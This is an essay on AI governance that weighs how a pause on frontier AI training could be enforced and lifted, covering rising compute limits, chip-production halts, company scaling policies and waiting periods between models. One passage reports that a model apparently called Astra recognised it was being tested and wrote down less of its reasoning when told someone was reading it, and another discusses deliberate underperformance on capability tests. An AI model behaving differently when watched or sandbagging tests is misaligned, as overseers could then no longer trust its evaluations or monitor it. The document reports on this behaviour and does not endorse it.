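Several measures governments could use now, such as inspecting data centres and tracking large chip shipments, work best while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. Overseeing home computers would become important only after cheaper training had made a limit ineffective, and it is among the least developed measures. A pause would therefore be easiest to enforce in its early years, unless governments used that time to develop the tools they lack.

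Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, which is to stop making new AI chips worldwide. Advanced chip factories are huge, fragile and few, so rival states could independently check that they had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think this halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research or existing chips. It would also limit the hardware that contributes to the jump. However, if progress tripled the effectiveness of existing chips every year, they would be 243 times as effective after five years, so a delay of decades seems to depend on research slowing down as well.

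### Would a long pause need a police state?

Matthew Barnett based his conclusion about surveillance on the same erosion. He inferred from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. He argued that even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase.

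Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so he expected the temptation to be stronger than the one that sustains tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate. Better training methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, and stopping those would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He also feared that the habits of such a state would outlast the pause, much as people in eastern Germany still vote differently decades after reunification.

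Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause first. The nuclear case supports him. In 1963, governments feared each other's weapons intensely, but they gave up on banning underground tests because they could not agree on a few inspections a year. Governments that feared extinction might accept more inspections, but they would have to accept them on behalf of every company and university with a room full of chips.

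Another participant in the debate doubted that either outcome was necessary. If AI had barely advanced by 2230, he would guess that strong norms and controls on specialised hardware were responsible, and that people had become better at telling dangerous computing from harmless. This is plausible as long as dangerous training needs equipment that only a few factories can make. Matthew Barnett's argument becomes much stronger if ordinary computers are enough.

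Governments might also keep the pause in law but stop trying to enforce it fully. Large companies with reputations to protect would still obey, while secret projects and foreign governments continued development. The safest developers would then be the most likely to have paused, and a regulator worried about this might prefer to lift the pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies face the same problem when they try to stop alone. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

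The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

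Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It says it will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has that lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet. Neither promise applies when its rivals are close behind and less careful, which is when it would lose the most by pausing.

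Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons besides competition for giving up the promise: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. The company had also always been able to revise the policy. It says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected.

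In November, nine months after the change, Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks on its own. Competitive pressure evidently allows a short pause. But Anthropic would no longer promise an open-ended one regardless of what its rivals did, and a national government facing a foreign rival might also be unwilling to. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. A domestic pause would solve that problem between American companies, but not between the United States and China.

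### Lifting early or holding on

A regulator that fears a rival will break a pause has a reason to lift it while the companies it regulates are still ahead. This works against the incentive to extend the pause for fear of a jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

The earlier example can be extended to show how these fears combine. In that example, the risk of catastrophe on lifting the pause starts at 20%, and waiting reduces it because safety work outpaces the jump. The extended version adds a fixed chance each year that a rival breaks the pause before the regulator lifts it, setting off a hurried race with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the overall risk if the regulator plans to lift the pause after a given time.

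| Planned length of pause | If no rival breaks it | If there is a 10% chance of a break each year | If there is a 25% chance of a break each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **1 year** | 16.4% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| **2 years** | 13.4% | 16.6% | 20.7% |
| **3 years** | 11.0% | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| **5 years** | 7.4% | 16.6% | 24.6% |

If there is no risk that a rival will break the pause, the regulator should keep waiting. If the risk is 10% a year, the best length is about three years, and a 25% risk removes nearly all the benefit of pausing. These numbers are invented, and the real risk would not stay fixed. It would probably rise as training became cheaper and easier to hide, which would favour a shorter pause. Good inspection would lower the risk and make a longer pause worthwhile.

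Because of this jump, breaking the pause becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. In Gan's model, a rival that starts cheating after two years catches the halted leader in under six months, about half the time it would have needed at the start. The United States took almost eight months to return to atmospheric nuclear testing in 1962. A leading country that took as long to restart AI training after a two-year pause would lose its lead before it was ready. AI companies could probably restart faster, because their engineers and chips would have stayed busy with existing models, but the same readiness would make it easier for a rival to cheat.

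The overhang that makes an official afraid to lift the pause also makes it more dangerous to be the last to resume. While inspectors can show that everyone is complying, the official can worry mainly about the jump in capabilities that would follow the end of the pause. Once officials doubt that others are complying, the pause could end very quickly, as the moratorium on nuclear testing did in September 1961. Governments would then resume because a rival had, regardless of what their safety researchers had found or what exit condition they had written into the law.

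## Lifting a pause in steps

A government can avoid both a sudden jump and an endless pause by letting developers resume gradually. It can raise a compute limit on a schedule, require safeguards for each level of capability, restrict the supply of chips, or make developers wait between generations of models.

### A limit that rises every year

In the earlier example of a two-year pause, chips and methods improved enough to give developers 18 times the effective compute of the last permitted run. Suppose the government lets the limit on effective compute rise fourfold a year instead of abolishing it. The limit then reaches 18 times its old level after

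log 18 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.1 years

If growth is normally 15-fold a year, an illustrative figure, then a limit that rises fourfold a year allows about six months of normal progress each year, so capabilities would advance at roughly half their usual speed. Once the limit reaches what developers could do without it, the government can repeal it without causing a jump in capabilities.

This calculation includes only the overhang that existed when the pause ended. Chips and methods would keep improving during the release, so the limit has to rise faster than they improve.

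| Growth in potential effective compute during the release | Time to catch up if the limit rises 4× a year | Time to catch up if the limit rises 8× a year |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| **Methods only (1.7× a year)** | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| **Chips only (2.5× a year)** | 6.1 years | 2.5 years |
| **Both, as during the pause (4.25× a year)** | Never | 4.6 years |
| **Normal growth (15× a year)** | Never | Never |

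If chips and methods kept improving as they did during the pause, a fourfold limit would never catch up. It would permanently slow progress, and repealing it at any point would cause a jump. If growth returned to normal, the limit could catch up only by rising more than 15-fold a year, so capabilities would have to advance faster than before the pause. A regulator who wants the limit to become unnecessary therefore has to accept faster progress for a while or also slow the improvement of chips and methods.

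A law would probably count operations rather than effective compute. For effective compute to rise fourfold a year, the legal limit can rise only about 2.4-fold a year if methods improve 1.7-fold, and it has to fall by 60% a year if they improve tenfold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and lower it when a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. They point out that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

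The rise doesn't have to be steady. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends moving slowly through the range of capability where work to reduce risk does the most good. If that range came late, the regulator could allow a fourfold rise in the first year and a doubling each year after. Without new growth, releasing the overhang would take 3.2 years.

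An enforced rising limit also weakens Barnett's case for repeated extensions, because the next step still raises the limit only fourfold, however much compute has accumulated. The official can postpone a step without making it more dangerous, but a longer delay would make a collapse of the whole system worse.

### Holding back the chips

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It relies on an agreement between the United States and China that holds back software progress while computing power keeps growing. The plan's supporters want that computing power partly because it lets developers build large models whose reasoning people can read.

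The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if the agreement ends, the unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up the takeoff about fivefold. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would therefore last about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040.

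The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could destroy them, and the chips would stop working without regular messages from that country. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting that it would lose its own, and probably chip factories and much of its industry. A few days of hesitation might be enough for the cheating country to win.

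Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. Its main argument is that this keeps options open, because governments can make more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy enormous data centres once they had built them. Forethought is not sure that the plan would be safer overall, because better methods might produce systems whose reasoning people can't read, and methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

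The risk added by stored compute depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. If a takeoff was almost certain to end in catastrophe anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a takeoff, stockpiling chips might create the danger the pause was supposed to avoid.

In the earlier example, stopping chip growth for the whole two-year pause would leave an overhang of 2.9 times instead of 18. A limit that rose fourfold a year would then catch up in about 15 months, even if methods kept improving. But the government would still have to decide when to allow chip production again. That decision would be less frightening than lifting a ban on training, because factories and data centres take time to expand and supply would probably recover over months or years.

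A production quota that rose each year could work like a rising limit on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues include quotas among the tools for a pause, along with chips that physically enforce a compute limit. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready.

### Thresholds relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would require sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold and limit how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits would rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable.

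Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. A model that typically gives a one-in-ten probability to the piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI has started to publish its own scores.

Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, but two companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and split it into tokens the same way. A model trained on the test text would also score better than it should. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, so the score can't by itself show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. A legal threshold based on perplexity would need other tests to connect the score to intelligence.

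For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the safeguards to concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Recent experience suggests that this condition could be hard to meet. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra recognised that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers could not tell whether it was safe.

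Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

Neither man asks for a general pause, but a company that reached a threshold without the required safeguards would have to stop there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this clearer on 22 November when he proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The pause would begin only when a developer reached the limit, and it would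 end when the technical milestone was met. If researchers never reached the milestone, the limit would be permanent.

A milestone also has to be defined before developers need it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level safeguards without the detailed definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version included capability thresholds for the fourth level.

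A voluntary policy let the company continue when part of the next standard was missing. A law that forbade the next step until a regulator had written the standard would instead make companies wait, so a slow regulator could turn one stage of lifting the pause into a de facto ban.

### Waiting periods between models

Dario Amodei published a proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

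Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it will not apply each model that advances the frontier to research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training. The company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

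A wait can delay progress by more than its length because it also holds up the research that the new model would have done. Lifland estimates that a required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He assumes, generously, that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, and says the estimates are very uncertain.

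*How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer lag, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI systems were doing most of the research. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly might accept such a rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly.

The AI Futures Project also proposes controlling how companies divide their compute, and this proposal comes closest to a plan for leaving a pause. At first, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. The government could then lower that requirement to about 70%, reserve about 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, and leave about 5% for improving capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a cap of 15% on capability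 research, compared with 64% in its example of an unrestricted company, and estimates that the cap would delay a takeoff by about a year.

Some of these restrictions loosen with time and others need a decision.

| Proposal | What developers may do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's waiting period** | Use a new model to build its successors after 60–90 days | Each wait ends |
| **Anthropic's trial** | The same after 14 days | Each wait ends |
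| **AI Futures Project's lag** | Use models at least nine months old in AI research | Each model becomes available |
| **A capability freeze** | Use only models below a fixed level in AI research | The freeze continues |
| **Larsen and Dean's cap** | Spend up to 15% of compute on capabilities | The cap continues |
| **OpenAI's thresholds** | Build models up to an agreed level | The threshold stays |

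In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a deployment lag or a freeze, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag, because a cap slows development immediately while a lag has more effect later.

Neither Amodei's proposal nor OpenAI's was designed for the end of a pause, and Amodei rejects a pause altogether. A waiting period before companies can use a new model in research would not limit the first jump in capability after a pause. After a two-year pause, every existing model would be old enough to use, so companies could train the first new model at full speed. The rule would take effect only afterward, when it would stop that much stronger model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. A capability threshold could limit the first jump, but only if regulators could predict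 a model's abilities before its training finished. A staged exit would therefore need a limit on the first training run as well as a wait after it.

### What regulators would have to check

To enforce a rising compute limit, inspectors must know how many operations each run uses and how quickly methods are improving. To enforce a waiting period, they must know what each model is doing, since a company could call capability research ordinary software work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every such rule depends on verified reports of how companies use their compute. Without these reports, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

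Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this might work in the longer version of their compute-cap proposal. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the model, the data and the person or system responsible, and auditors would check the logs. They think their basic method is not robust enough to enforce a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using the permitted 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

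Safety research poses another problem because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of work that counts towards the minimum share of compute for safety, so a company that used that compute for capability research would pay for it and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the project would start with a minimum of about 5% and allow some redactions.

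Capability tests can also underestimate a model, because a company has a reason to make its model perform badly if a high score brings stricter rules. Auditors could train the model further on the test tasks to see what it can really do, and check the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Whether the schedule would hold

A published timetable doesn't bind the officials who have to carry it out. If every step needs approval, each one faces the same fear of blame and the same veto players that make a pause hard to lift. Releasing an 18-fold overhang by doubling the limit each time takes five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of being approved on time, the chance that all five go ahead on schedule is only 33%. Fourfold steps would need only three approvals, raising the chance to 51%, but each larger jump would be technically riskier.

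The law could instead make the limit rise by default, on a timetable, unless somebody stops it. An official who allowed a scheduled step could then share the blame with the legislature that wrote the timetable. If only a new law could stop the rise, the American veto players would protect the timetable just as they would protect a pause with no end date. But the limit could then keep rising after a serious accident. As a compromise, the law could let an agency freeze one step for a few months, with the rise resuming unless the legislature voted to prolong the freeze.

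Amodei's proposal gives the agency more freedom. The agency could start with a 60-day wait and keep lengthening it, and Amodei doesn't suggest a maximum. If the wait reached several years, companies could still train new models but could not use them to speed up research. A legal maximum would prevent the wait from growing indefinitely, but the agency might reach that maximum just when a longer wait was needed.

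Companies may press for faster steps, because they would know how much compute they had waiting and each step would bring them closer to using it. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Companies would also pressure anyone who assessed their safety case. The AI Futures Project considers fixed compute shares harder to manipulate, because an auditor can compare them with a number, and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

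Companies might instead agree on a schedule among themselves. American competition law makes this difficult, because prosecutors or rivals could treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in existing exemptions and recommends involving the government. OpenAI's shared thresholds would probably need official support, both to reduce this legal risk and to stop companies from leaving when a threshold became inconvenient.

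International competition limits how long a schedule can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped. A country acting alone would lose its lead if it paused for two years and then spent another two releasing the overhang, so a schedule that long requires an international agreement.

If that agreement collapsed halfway, developers could use whatever compute remained. With no new growth, a fourfold increase over one year would reduce the original 18-fold overhang to 4.5-fold, or about seven months of normal progress. But if chips and methods had kept improving as fast as they did during the pause, the overhang would still be about 19-fold, so the jump would be no smaller than before the year of careful steps.
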